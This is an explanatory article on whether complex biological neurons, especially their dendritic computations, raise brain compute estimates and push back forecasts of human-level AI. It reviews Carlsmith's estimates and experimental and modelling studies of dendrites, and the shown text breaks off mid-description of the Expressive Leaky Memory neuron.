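# Neuron complexity, brain compute estimates and AI forecasts

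## Why would complex neurons mean that human-level AI is further off?

A brain compute estimate is an estimate of the computing speed needed to do what a human brain does. Since the 1980s researchers have used such estimates to forecast when machines might match people at intellectual work, reasoning that a computer much weaker than a brain probably can't do a brain's job. Most of the estimates come from counting the connections between brain cells and treating each connection as a very simple device. Some neuroscientists and AI researchers think this leaves out most of the brain's computation, because a single brain cell, through the branching fibres that collect its inputs, computes far more than the simple unit of an artificial neural network. If they are right, the brain has far more computing power than the counts suggest, and machines have further to go to match it.

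### Neurons and their artificial counterparts

Neurons are the brain's main signalling cells. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives the usual figure of 86 billion neurons in a human brain, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. Alain Goriely (2024) disputes the precision of that figure in *Eighty-six billion and counting* and gives a range of 61 to 99 billion. The dispute hardly matters for brain compute estimates, because the people who produce them round the number of neurons to 10^11.

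A typical neuron has a cell body, called the soma, and two kinds of extension. The dendrites branch like a tree and receive signals from other cells. The axon is a single long fibre that carries signals away and splits at its far end. Where an axon's ending meets another neuron, usually on a dendrite, the two cells form a synapse.

The signals are electrical. A neuron keeps a small voltage across its membrane by pumping charged atoms in and out. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and the voltage briefly jumps, which is called a spike or action potential. The spike runs down the axon, and at each synapse it can trigger the release of chemicals that open channels in the receiving cell, raising or lowering its voltage. Neuroscientists summarise the expected size of this effect in one number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, which is a large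 part of how brains learn.

The unit of an artificial neural network is a loose copy of this scheme. It takes in a list of numbers x1, x2, …, xn, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

output = f(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn)

The function f has to be nonlinear, meaning that its graph is not a straight line. A common choice turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. If f were linear, many layers of units could compute no more than a single weighted sum can. In the analogy with biology, the weights stand for synapses and the output for the rate at which a neuron spikes.

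The formula has no counterpart to dendrites and simply adds all the inputs together. Neuroscientists' point neuron model of the biological cell also leaves dendrites out. In real dendrites, two inputs that land close together on a branch can produce a response that differs from the sum of their separate effects, which is called a dendritic nonlinearity. Some dendrites can also generate spikes locally, before anything reaches the soma.

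### Counting operations

Computer scientists measure this kind of work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single step, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measures the total amount of work, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures how fast it is done.

The distinction matters because training an AI model and running it take very different amounts of compute. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce the model, and running compute is the FLOP/s it needs in use. A brain compute estimate is also a rate, so running compute is its natural counterpart. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train,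 a billion times more. A V100, a graphics chip that cost around $10,000 when he wrote, performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s. At that speed it could classify 10,000 pictures per second but would need about a day to repeat the training.

Carlsmith's report, which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts, is the usual reference for such estimates. Its simplest calculation multiplies three quantities:

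10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s

The number of synapses can be estimated from the number of neurons, each of which has on average 1,000 to 10,000 synapses. The average firing rate is harder to estimate. Some neurons can exceed 100 spikes per second, and recordings alone may overstate the average because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith gives most weight to evidence from energy use. He cites a 2003 calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The same calculation put the average in the cortex at 0.16 spikes per second.

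The third factor is the computation needed for one spike arriving at one synapse. Because a spike is all or nothing, a program can add the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage without multiplying anything, and one addition is one FLOP. (Carlsmith credits this simple model to Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.) This factor assumes a simple neuron, since it includes no extra FLOPs for anything a dendrite might do with the input after it arrives.

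Older estimates used the same multiplication and often came out higher, mostly because they assumed faster firing. In 1989, Ralph Merkle assumed 10 spikes per second and 10^15 synapses, and got 10^16 synapse operations per second. In 1998, Nick Bostrom assumed about 100 spikes per second and got 10^17 operations per second. The agreement among such estimates is weaker support than it looks because, as Carlsmith points out, they share a method and would all be unreliable if that method were wrong.

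To allow for error, Carlsmith also considers up to 100 FLOP per spike, which raises the top of his range to 10^17 FLOP/s. He judges it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed below 10%. Later authors have mostly adopted the middle figure. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), for instance, describes at some length how badly neurons translate into arithmetic, but then adopts Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s.

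### Dating AI by its hardware

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power without counting synapses. He started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which he took to detect edges and motion. A human retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second. Robot vision programs of the time needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching a retina would take 10^9 instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second. As a check, Moravec compared this estimate with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which ran at about a thirtieth of that speed. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess.

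Moravec turned the number into a date by plotting how much computing $1,000 had bought over the century. He chose that price because a machine that does what any person can do makes economic sense only if it costs less than a person. Computer performance seemed to be doubling every 12 months in the late 1990s, and by extending the curve he projected that $1,000 would buy a brain-scale machine in the 2020s.

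In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil based his estimate on connections instead. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gave 2×10^16 calculations per second. He also used the price of $1,000, and projected that this much computing would cost that little by around 2023, assuming that the growth rate of computing per dollar would itself keep increasing.

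Moravec and Kurzweil both considered the complexity of neurons. Moravec's total works out at 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he conceded was "probably not enough to simulate an actual neuron". He argued that simulating neurons was unnecessary, because his estimate was for efficient programs that reproduce what assemblies of a thousand neurons do together, whatever goes on inside each cell. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated that reproducing the function of every brain region would take 10^16 calculations per second, and that simulating the important nonlinearities in every neuron and connection would take 10^19. He used the lower figure to predict when AI hardware would arrive. He had already written that an error of several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) would move his dates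 by only a few years.

Both also knew that speed alone would not make a machine intelligent. Kurzweil called processing power "a necessary but not sufficient condition" in *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), and expected the software to come from copying the brain's design. Carlsmith adds the cost of training, which the older forecasts left out of their dates. With current methods, developers get the software by training, so forecasters also have to estimate when developers can afford the training compute.

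### The argument from complex neurons

The case for later AI keeps the hardware method and changes one of its inputs. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. A biological neuron does much more than a weighted sum followed by a nonlinearity.
2. So the brain uses much more compute than synapse counts suggest.
3. An AI system must match that compute to match the brain.
4. The compute available for AI grows at a limited rate.

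So human-level AI will come later than forecasts based on synapse counts imply.

This argument implies only that human-level AI will arrive later than the synapse-based estimate suggests. Concluding that it is far off also requires estimates of how many times too low that figure is and how fast compute grows. A factor of 1,000, for example, is about ten doublings, which could take a long or short time depending on the growth rate.

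Whether a neuron does much more than a weighted sum is an empirical question. The evidence comes from recordings of dendrites, in tissue slices and in living animals, and from attempts to predict a neuron's output with models of varying complexity. The best-known attempt needed a seven-layer artificial network to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. Carlsmith's experts repeatedly pointed out that nobody can record from, or stimulate, all of a neuron's synapses at once, so it is difficult to know which of a dendrite's possible responses occur in a behaving animal.

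Evidence that neurons are complex isn't enough to show that the brain's compute figure is high. A cell can be intricate in ways that don't affect the signals it sends, and a complicated response may have an approximation that takes little compute. The relevant evidence for premise 2 is the number of FLOP/s required by the simplest model that still gets a neuron's signals right, along with independent checks such as the brain's energy budget. Opinions differ widely. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 FLOP/s as its working figure, but it also holds that counting what dendrites do before a spike, and then the brain's slower chemical and glial processes (glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells), raises the estimate by orders of magnitude.

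Premise 3 concerns machines more than brains. Carlsmith compares his project to planning a brick bridge by studying the only existing bridge across the river. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but not how few would work. If a brain compute estimate only gives an amount that is enough, an AI system might need much less, or an inefficient one might need more. Forecasters still use the brain as a benchmark. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that the hardest tasks take about as much compute to run as a human brain. It starts from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s and, because the brain is so efficient, raises the figure to 10^24 FLOP per year, or about 3×10^16 FLOP/s. The direct way to test such an assumption is to look at what AI systems can do and how much compute they use.

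Evidence about the supply of compute comes from chip prices, what developers are willing to spend, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the amount they need. Moravec thought computer power set the pace of AI research. In an exchange about his paper on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked him whose computer power he meant, the typical AI researcher's or the most that any could get. The choice makes a large difference to the forecast date. By Moravec's figures, the biggest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power, and their successors would exceed it a decade later, well before a $1,000 machine could. He set those machines aside because he thought nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars of computing on imitating one person.

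## What can a single neuron compute?

Dendrites contain ion channels that can amplify, suppress or combine inputs before they reach the soma. Showing what these channels can do is easier than showing what they normally do. A slice of brain tissue survives in a salt solution for hours, so experimenters can attach electrodes to a chosen dendrite, but the slice has lost most of the inputs it had in the intact brain. In a simulation, researchers control every synapse, though the result depends on the channels and input patterns they program. Recordings from living animals capture dendrites in normal use, but Carlsmith's experts noted that they never capture all of a neuron's synapses at once.

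### How dendrites change their inputs

A dendrite's membrane leaks and its interior resists the flow of current, so even without special channels it behaves like a leaky electrical cable. Signals from distant branches reach the soma weaker and later than signals from nearby ones, as Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*. For a steady signal, the voltage falls off roughly exponentially:

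voltage at the soma = voltage at the synapse × e^(−distance/λ)

The length constant λ is the distance over which a signal shrinks to about 37% of its starting size. *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues, 2020) reports a λ of 195 micrometres, measured in slices of human cortex. With that value, a signal from 400 micrometres away arrives at about 13% of its starting size.

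A modeller can largely account for passive filtering in a point neuron model by giving distant synapses smaller weights and slower responses. But passive dendrites aren't perfectly linear. The current through an open synaptic channel is proportional to the gap between the membrane's voltage and the voltage at which the current would stop. Each excitatory input narrows that gap for its neighbours, so two inputs close together on a passive branch produce less than the sum of their separate effects.

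NMDA receptors have the opposite effect. At a typical excitatory synapse, the chemical glutamate acts on two types of receptor. AMPA receptors let current in straight away. A magnesium ion blocks NMDA receptors until the membrane partly depolarises, meaning its voltage rises from its negative resting level. When several neighbouring synapses are active together, their AMPA currents depolarise the branch and unblock the NMDA receptors, which let in more current and depolarise the branch further. This produces an NMDA spike, a large local rise in voltage that outlasts the inputs that started it. Patel and colleagues compare this to a logical AND, which gives an output only when all its inputs are present.

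Experiments on slices of rat cortex support this account. When researchers stimulated two nearby points on one thin branch, the combined response followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, so two inputs that each had little effect alone could have a large effect together. When they stimulated two different branches, the combined response was the sum of the separate responses. A neuron with more branches can therefore produce more separate NMDA spikes. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a review of simulation work, gives about 25 independent NMDA spikes for a human cell and 14 for a rat cell.

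Dendrites can also produce calcium spikes, which are best known from pyramidal cells in layer 5 of the rodent cortex. Pyramidal cells are the cortex's main excitatory neurons. Each has a long apical dendrite that rises towards the brain's surface and shorter basal dendrites around the soma. When the upper part of the apical dendrite depolarises enough, calcium channels open and produce a large, long-lasting voltage rise, which can make the soma fire a burst of spikes. Inputs near the top of the dendrite can then strongly affect the cell's output, whereas they would otherwise fade almost completely on the way to the soma.

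A spike that starts near the soma travels back into the dendrites as well as down the axon, so a branch depolarises shortly after the cell fires. If synapses on that branch are active at the same moment, the two depolarisations combine and let in calcium, which can change the strength of those synapses. The coincidence can also affect the cell's output. In 1999, Matthew Larkum and two colleagues showed in slices of rat cortex that a weak input to the top of a layer 5 cell could trigger a calcium spike if a spike from the soma arrived at about the same time.

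These returning spikes also fade with distance, with a length constant of 290 micrometres in the human cells that Gidon and colleagues recorded. Ten spikes at 50 per second produced no calcium signal in the far apical branches, while ten at 200 per second reached most of the apical dendrite.

### The neuron as a two-layer network

If each branch applies its own sigmoid to its own inputs, a neuron looks like a small artificial network. Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003) tested this idea in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, using a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. They activated dozens of synapses across the apical dendrites and tried to predict the simulated cell's firing rate with a short formula:

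b_i = s(w_i1·x_i1 + w_i2·x_i2 + …) for each branch i

firing rate = g(a_1·b_1 + a_2·b_2 + … + a_m·b_m)

Here x_i1, x_i2 and so on are the inputs to branch i, the w's are their weights, s is the branch's sigmoid function, and b_i is the branch's output. The soma weights the outputs of all m branches by the a's, adds them and applies its own function g. A cell of this type has several dozen thin end branches, each serving as one unit in the first layer.

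Suppose that s gives 0.1 when one synapse on a branch is active and 0.8 when two are. Two active synapses then contribute 0.8 if they are on the same branch but only 0.2 if they are on different branches. A point neuron would respond identically in both cases. In the two-layer model, the output depends on which synapses share a branch, so the cell can respond strongly to some combinations of inputs and weakly to others.

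The two-layer formula explained 94% of the variance in the simulated cell's firing rate, compared with 82% for a single layer. Local processing in the branches improved the prediction, but a weighted sum alone explained most of the variance. The test was fairly easy, because the synapses fired at constant rates and the formula had to predict only an average rate, not the timing of spikes. Later simulations in *Challenging the point neuron dogma* extended the two-layer description to basket cells, a type of inhibitory neuron.

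The first layer's small size matters for brain compute estimates because a few dozen sigmoids add little arithmetic to a cell that already has to weigh thousands of inputs.

### Exclusive-or in human dendrites

Most early work on active dendrites used rodents, because living human brain tissue is hard to get. Gidon and colleagues used cortex that surgeons had removed while treating 27 people with epilepsy and three with brain tumours. The tissue came from outside the seizure focus or tumour and was presumably healthy. They cut it into slices about a third of a millimetre thick, attached one electrode to a cell's soma and another to its apical dendrite, and injected current through each in turn.

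Current injected far out on the dendrite often set off spikes that started there. A sodium channel blocker didn't stop these spikes, but cadmium, which blocks calcium channels, did. The team named them dendritic calcium action potentials, or dCaAPs. In 17 of 37 cells they triggered spikes at the soma, and in the other 20 they stayed in the dendrite.

The dCaAPs were largest when the current only just reached threshold and shrank as it increased. On average, a current 39% above threshold reduced them to about 37% of full size. This is unusual, because a spike at the soma is about the same size however strong the stimulus, and other known dendritic spikes in the cortex grow as the stimulus gets stronger. In one cell, dendritic currents of 260 and 275 picoamperes made the soma fire, but weaker and stronger currents did not.

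A response that weakens in this way allows a dendrite to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. The artificial unit described earlier can't compute XOR if it simply fires when its weighted sum exceeds a threshold θ. It must stay silent when both inputs are off, so θ can't be below zero. It must fire for either input alone, so w1 and w2 must each exceed θ. Their sum then also exceeds θ, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on. The review *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* recounts how early artificial networks with no layer between input and output faced this limit.

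Now suppose that each of two inputs, X and Y, delivers exactly the threshold current to a dendrite with the average response that Gidon and colleagues measured:

| X | Y | Combined current (threshold = 1) | Size of dCaAP | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | full | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | full | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | about 8% of full | 0 |

However, nobody recorded a human neuron solving XOR with real synaptic inputs. The slice experiments showed the unusual response to injected current, and Gidon and colleagues then built that response into a simulated cell with two groups of 25 excitatory synapses. Either group alone produced a full dCaAP, but both together produced a much smaller one. Adding inhibition restored the spike by bringing the total input back towards the level that produces the largest response. Later simulations in *Neuronal XOR computation requires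 temporally activated synaptic information* also produced a response that rose and then fell as input increased, but only when the model included calcium channels. Without them, the response rose and levelled off.

It is also unclear how often the result would reach other neurons. Gidon and colleagues propose that the apical dendrite computes XOR while the soma computes OR, firing if either input or both are present. The best evidence that the dendritic effect can carry through to the cell's output is that stronger current to the dendrite made the soma fire less in 4 of 12 suitable cells.

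Even if neurons regularly compute XOR, this adds little to their computing power. Three standard artificial units can also compute it. One detects whether at least one input is active, another detects whether both are, and the third subtracts the second result from the first. A single unit can compute XOR if its function f rises and then falls. The human recordings are good evidence that a neuron can do something a standard unit can't, but they don't justify raising a brain compute estimate by several orders of magnitude.

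These results also do not show that human dendrites are more powerful in general. Gidon and colleagues found human layer 2/3 dendrites more excitable than those of rodents, but they also cite work that found human layer 5 dendrites less excitable than those of rodents. In *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, Fişek and Häusser (2020) treat the two sets of recordings as early signs that dendrites may compute differently in different species. Larkum, who worked on the human layer 2/3 study, said in an article published by the Einstein Center for Neurosciences in Berlin that almost nothing was known about these dendrites in other species, and that information was missing on how they operate when the whole brain is active.

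### What a modelled neuron can learn

Another way to measure a neuron's power is to test a model of one on a task, as Ilenna Jones and Konrad Kording (2021) did in *Might a Single Neuron Solve Interesting Machine Learning Problems...?* They represented a dendrite as a branching tree of simple threshold units, each passing its result towards the soma, and trained the tree on standard image sets of clothing and handwritten characters. The trees performed well, and did better when each pixel connected to several branches. Requiring branches to join in pairs reduced their performance.

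In effect, Jones and Kording trained an artificial network with the wiring of a dendrite. Their results suggest that this wiring allows useful computation, but they don't show whether the channels in real dendrites implement the necessary functions or whether a real neuron could learn the weights.

More biological detail doesn't necessarily make a modelled cell a better learner. *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell* (2020), from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, applied the learning rule of the perceptron, a single artificial threshold unit, to a detailed simulation of a layer 5 cell. The simulated cell learned to classify patterns about as accurately as an ordinary perceptron, and its active dendrites had little effect on its performance on this task.

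Dendrites should help more when the answer depends on combinations of inputs. Jones, Richards and colleagues (2026) designed such a task for *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination*. Each example had 200 numbers, divided into 20 groups of 10, and the numbers within a group tended to rise and fall together. The four classes differed only in which numbers were grouped together. Each number on its own had the same distribution in every class, so a single layer of ordinary units couldn't solve the task.

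Jones and colleagues trained a network of four simplified neurons, one for each class. In a typical version, each neuron had seven compartments: four outer branches, two inner ones and a soma. The branches had a threshold response modelled on NMDA spikes, and inhibition in them reduced the effect of excitation by a proportion instead of subtracting a fixed amount. During training, the program removed synapses whose weights had shrunk almost to zero and put new ones elsewhere on the dendritic tree.

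Jones and colleagues trained 320 such networks, with every combination of these three features switched on or off. Good performance required all three. Synapses carrying related inputs also came to cluster on the same outer branches, as biologists have observed after learning in the cortex and hippocampus. Performance dropped when the researchers shuffled the learned connections but left the branch responses unchanged. The shuffle changed more than the clusters, so they don't claim to have shown that clustering itself improves performance.

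This shows more directly than XOR that dendrites can be useful for learning, but it is still a simulation of very small neurons. The simulated neurons learned by gradient descent, the standard training method for artificial networks, which calculates how each weight affects the final error. How a living neuron could get that information is an open question. Artificial networks can also handle relationships between inputs by adding a layer, so the result doesn't show that a brain's work requires an exceptional amount of compute.

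### Dendrites under lifelike conditions

Recordings from living animals confirm that dendrites are active in intact brains as well as in slices. In *Dynamics of cortical dendritic membrane potential and spikes in freely behaving rats*, James Moore, Pascal Ravassard and colleagues (2017) recorded for days from what they took to be the thin outer dendrites of cortical neurons, and found spike rates 5 to 10 times higher than typical rates at the soma. Many of these dendritic spikes evidently never produce an output from the cell, so counting output spikes misses much of a neuron's electrical activity. This doesn't imply that synapse-based estimates are 5 to 10 times too low, because they already count every input spike that reaches a synapse, and one dendritic spike can result from many such inputs.

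Dendritic spikes also seem to affect what neurons respond to. Many cells in the visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. Spencer Smith, Ikuko Smith and colleagues recorded from single dendrites in the visual cortex of living mice while showing them moving stripes (*Dendritic spikes enhance stimulus selectivity in cortical neurons in vivo*, 2013). They concluded that dendritic spikes sharpened the cells' preference for particular angles.

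A dendrite can have a strong effect of this kind and still be easy to approximate. In *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018) asked how complicated a formula must be to predict the voltage at the soma under realistic input. They adjusted the inputs to a detailed simulation of a layer 2/3 cell until its dendrites behaved like those in the living-mouse recordings. The cell had more than 600 excitatory synapses, whose firing rates fluctuated between about 5 and 20 spikes per second.

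Ujfalussy and colleagues then fitted simpler models to the simulated cell and tested them on data not used for fitting. The simplest models gave each input an adjustable size and time course, added the inputs up, and in some cases applied one nonlinear function to the total. These explained about 90% of the variance in the soma's voltage. A model with 23 separate nonlinear units, arranged to follow the branches of the dendrite, explained 91.5%. Across a wide range of other input patterns, extra layers improved the prediction by at most 2 percentage points.

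Part of the explanation is that simple laboratory stimuli can exaggerate the differences between dendrites. Ujfalussy and colleagues varied the ratio of NMDA to AMPA receptors in their simulated cell. When they stimulated a few neighbouring synapses in a regular sequence, as in a slice experiment, one version of the cell added its inputs almost linearly, another responded with more than the sum and a third with less. Under the lifelike input, all three produced nearly the same voltage at the soma. Conversely, two versions with different NMDA receptor dynamics looked identical in the simple test but behaved very differently under lifelike input. A cell's response in a slice therefore doesn't reliably predict what it does in a working brain.

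Active channels still made the effects of excitatory inputs larger and longer-lasting in the simulations than in a passive copy of the cell. But they mostly changed the weights and timing in a sum, which a simple formula can absorb. Simulations of two other cell types gave similar results. A purely linear model reached 95% accuracy for a granule cell from the cerebellum, which has short dendrites. For a hippocampal pyramidal cell, a single-unit model passed 90% and a two-layer model passed 95%, so a second layer helped there.

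Ujfalussy and colleagues sent each input through a fast and a slow channel at once, each with its own nonlinearity, and this raised accuracy more than increasing the number of units from 1 to 23. The fast channel roughly matched the behaviour of AMPA receptors, and the slow one that of NMDA receptors and inhibition. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, a later modelling paper, also describes inputs taking parallel routes through the same dendrites. These findings suggest that much of what a plain sum misses has to do with timing, and that a model that copies the cell's branching may not capture it.

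In *Dendritic computations captured by an effective point neuron model*, Songting Li and colleagues (2019) also tried to replace the dendrite with something simpler, using slice experiments and simulations. They found that adding up synaptic currents in the ordinary way underestimates inhibition. They therefore kept a point neuron but added a correction for each pair of interacting inputs, with one coefficient setting its size. The corrected model could detect coincidences, perform logical operations and distinguish directions of movement, all of which had been attributed to dendrites. It can still require a lot of computation, since 1,000 synapses form about 500,000 pairs, although only pairs that are active at about the same time contribute.

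These results make it doubtful that a neuron needs a very elaborate model, but they don't settle the matter. The 90% figure comes from simulated cells and applies only to the input patterns that Ujfalussy and colleagues tested. They didn't study the calcium spikes and bursts of layer 5 cells, or the role of dendritic spikes in learning. Fogel and Ujfalussy (2026) write in *Analysis of dendritic input currents during place field dynamics* that researchers still don't fully understand how dendritic currents contribute to a neuron's output in a living animal.

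How simple a neuron appears also depends on what a model of it has to predict. Ujfalussy and colleagues removed the soma's own spikes from their main simulations to study the underlying voltage, and most of what their models failed to predict came from sodium spikes in the dendrites. They accept that the missing 5 to 10% of the variance could affect exactly when a neuron fires. The researchers who needed a seven-layer network to imitate a cortical neuron were predicting individual spikes to the millisecond, which is a harder task.

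## Why did it take a deep network to imitate one cortical neuron?

Another way to measure a neuron's complexity is to train an artificial network to copy it and see how large the network has to be. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) did this with a simulated layer 5 pyramidal cell from a rat. They needed a network with seven layers to predict the cell's spikes to the millisecond.

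### Copying a simulated neuron

They first tried the method on a neuron whose complexity they already knew. An integrate-and-fire neuron is a point neuron that adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over time and spikes when the total reaches a threshold. Theirs had 100 synapses, and the effect of each input faded with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. They copied it with a network that had one hidden unit, meaning a single unit between the inputs and the output:

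h(t) = f(sum of w(s, k) × x(s, t − k) over all synapses s and delays k)

Here x(s, t − k) is 1 if a spike reached synapse s k milliseconds before time t, and 0 otherwise. The unit has a separate weight for each synapse at each delay up to 80 milliseconds. After training on 5,000 seconds of simulated activity, it predicted the neuron's spikes almost perfectly. Its weights were positive for excitatory synapses and negative for inhibitory ones, and they shrank with delay at the same rate as the neuron's inputs faded. So one artificial unit can imitate a point neuron, as long as its input includes recent spikes as well as current ones.

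The layer 5 cell was much harder to copy. Its 2011 simulation divides the neuron into 639 compartments and includes the channels that produce calcium spikes. Beniaguev and colleagues put one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each compartment, for a total of 1,278 inputs, and sent random spikes to all of them. The input rates kept changing, sometimes within a hundredth of a second and sometimes over a whole second. At its heaviest, the input was equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses firing once per second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses firing four times per second. The cell spiked about once per second on average.

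The artificial network received the same input spikes as the cell and had to predict both the cell's spikes and the voltage at its soma. The team first tried fully connected networks, in which only the first layer uses input from earlier time steps, and found no good fit at any depth or width. A temporal convolutional network (TCN) did better. Its later layers also use input from earlier time steps, so they can combine patterns that the layers before them detected at different moments. The successful TCN had seven layers with 128 units (or "channels") in each. Training each candidate network took two to seven days on a cluster of graphics chips.

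### How good the copy was

The seven-layer network explained 94.6% of the variance in the soma's voltage. The team scored its spike predictions by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that, given one random millisecond in which the cell spiked and one in which it didn't, the network assigns the first a higher chance of a spike. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1. The seven-layer network scored 0.9911, so it ranked about 0.9% of such pairs wrongly.

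Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) describes the result as 99% accuracy. That figure is easy to misread because the cell was silent in about 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so a program that never predicted a spike would be right 99.9% of the time. The AUC doesn't reward never predicting a spike, but it can still make a model look better than it is when spikes are rare. To turn the network's probabilities into definite predictions, Beniaguev and colleagues accepted false alarms in 0.2% of silent milliseconds, or about two per second for a cell that spikes about once per second. Some of these are near misses, because a prediction one millisecond early or late counts as wrong.

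A fully connected network with one hidden layer of 128 units scored 0.9769 on the same cell, which means it ranked about 2.3% of pairs wrongly. Going from one layer to seven removed more than half of these errors, though the shallow network was already far better than chance.

The 2021 version of *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, published in *Neuron*, reports that the network needed five to eight layers. Beniaguev told Quanta Magazine that he had expected three or four to be enough. The network also worked well on inputs very different from its training data, which suggests that it had captured the cell's general behaviour and not only its response to one kind of random input.

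### Why NMDA receptors matter so much

When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors, leaving only AMPA receptors to excite the cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could imitate it. That network scored 0.9913 and explained 95.0% of the voltage variance, slightly better than the seven-layer network had done on the intact cell. The altered cell kept its branching dendrites and calcium channels, so those alone don't make a cell hard to imitate. It was still more complicated than a point neuron, since a network with one hidden unit couldn't imitate it.

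NMDA receptors make prediction difficult because their current depends on activity at neighbouring synapses and fades slowly. In the simulation, the AMPA response faded with a time constant of 3 milliseconds and the NMDA response with one of 70 milliseconds. An input's effect can therefore depend on what its neighbours received tens of milliseconds earlier, and the effect of those inputs depended on still earlier ones. A network given only the input spikes has to reconstruct this chain of effects, which is probably why it needs several layers that combine inputs from different times.

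A single branch with NMDA receptors is much easier to copy. Beniaguev and colleagues also simulated one branch of a mouse layer 2/3 cell with nine excitatory synapses, and a network with four hidden units predicted its effect on the soma. One of the four units responded most to inputs that arrived in sequence from the tip of the branch towards the soma. When the team activated the nine synapses in different orders, the network's predictions of the peak voltage had a correlation of 0.99 with the true values, compared with 0.86 for an index that earlier researchers had designed for this purpose. A network seems to need many layers when hundreds of synapses on many branches interact.

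Removing the receptors also meant that synapses near the top of the apical dendrite lost almost all their influence on the cell's spikes, and the trained network's weights for them were close to zero. This complicates the comparison, because the cell became easier to predict partly because much of its dendrite no longer affected the output. The team also had to increase the input to keep the cell spiking about once per second.

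### What the size of the network measures

Seven layers of 128 units make about 900 units, but that doesn't necessarily mean one cortical neuron is worth 900 artificial ones. Michael London, who co-authored the study, warned against this conclusion in Quanta Magazine, saying that the relationship between a network's depth and its complexity isn't obvious. The article adds that needing about 1,000 units doesn't make a neuron 1,000 times as complex as one unit. A single very wide layer might also imitate the neuron, although it would probably need far more units and training data.

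The network was also copying a simulation, so the study compares one model with another, as the computational neuroscientist Grace Lindsay told the magazine. She thought real neurons might therefore be more complex than the result suggests. But they could also be easier to approximate in practice, if the inputs they receive in a working brain vary less than random ones.

The network size needed also depends on the accuracy required. For the cell without NMDA receptors, Beniaguev and colleagues raised the AUC from 0.9913 to 0.9959 by using a TCN with four layers of 64 units. If they had required 0.995, they would probably have concluded that even this simpler cell needs several layers. One layer would have been enough for the intact cell if they had accepted 0.97. The right standard depends on how much precision the rest of the brain needs in the timing of each spike, which the study didn't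 investigate.

Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an "upper bound" on the complexity of the simulated cell, which is the most important qualification for brain compute estimates. They searched only two families of networks, and a much smaller network might exist that their training never found. The argument that AI will arrive later requires a lower bound, meaning evidence that no small network could do the same job. Failing to find a small network is weak evidence of this, because the researchers may have searched among the wrong kinds of network.

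### A much smaller copy

Beniaguev and colleagues published their data so that others could look for more compact models. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) presents one with a few thousand parameters, or adjustable numbers, compared with the TCN's roughly 10 million.

Most of the TCN's parameters probably have little to do with dendrites. Each unit in its first layer has a separate weight for every input at every delay. The one-layer network that scored 0.9769 had 128 units, 1,278 inputs and a 43-millisecond window, which makes about 7 million weights. A TCN also has no memory, so at each millisecond it has to work from the whole window of recent spikes.

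The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron instead carries information forward in a short list of numbers called memory units. At every millisecond, it goes through four steps:

1. Each synapse keeps a trace of its recent spikes, which fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds.
2. A small network with one hidden layer takes in these traces and the current memory, and proposes a change to each memory unit.
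3. Each memory unit fades slightly and takes in its proposed change.
4. A weighted sum of the memory units gives the predicted voltage and the chance of a spike.

The third step follows the formula:

new memory = κ × old memory + λ × (1 − κ) × proposed change, where κ = e^(−1/τ)

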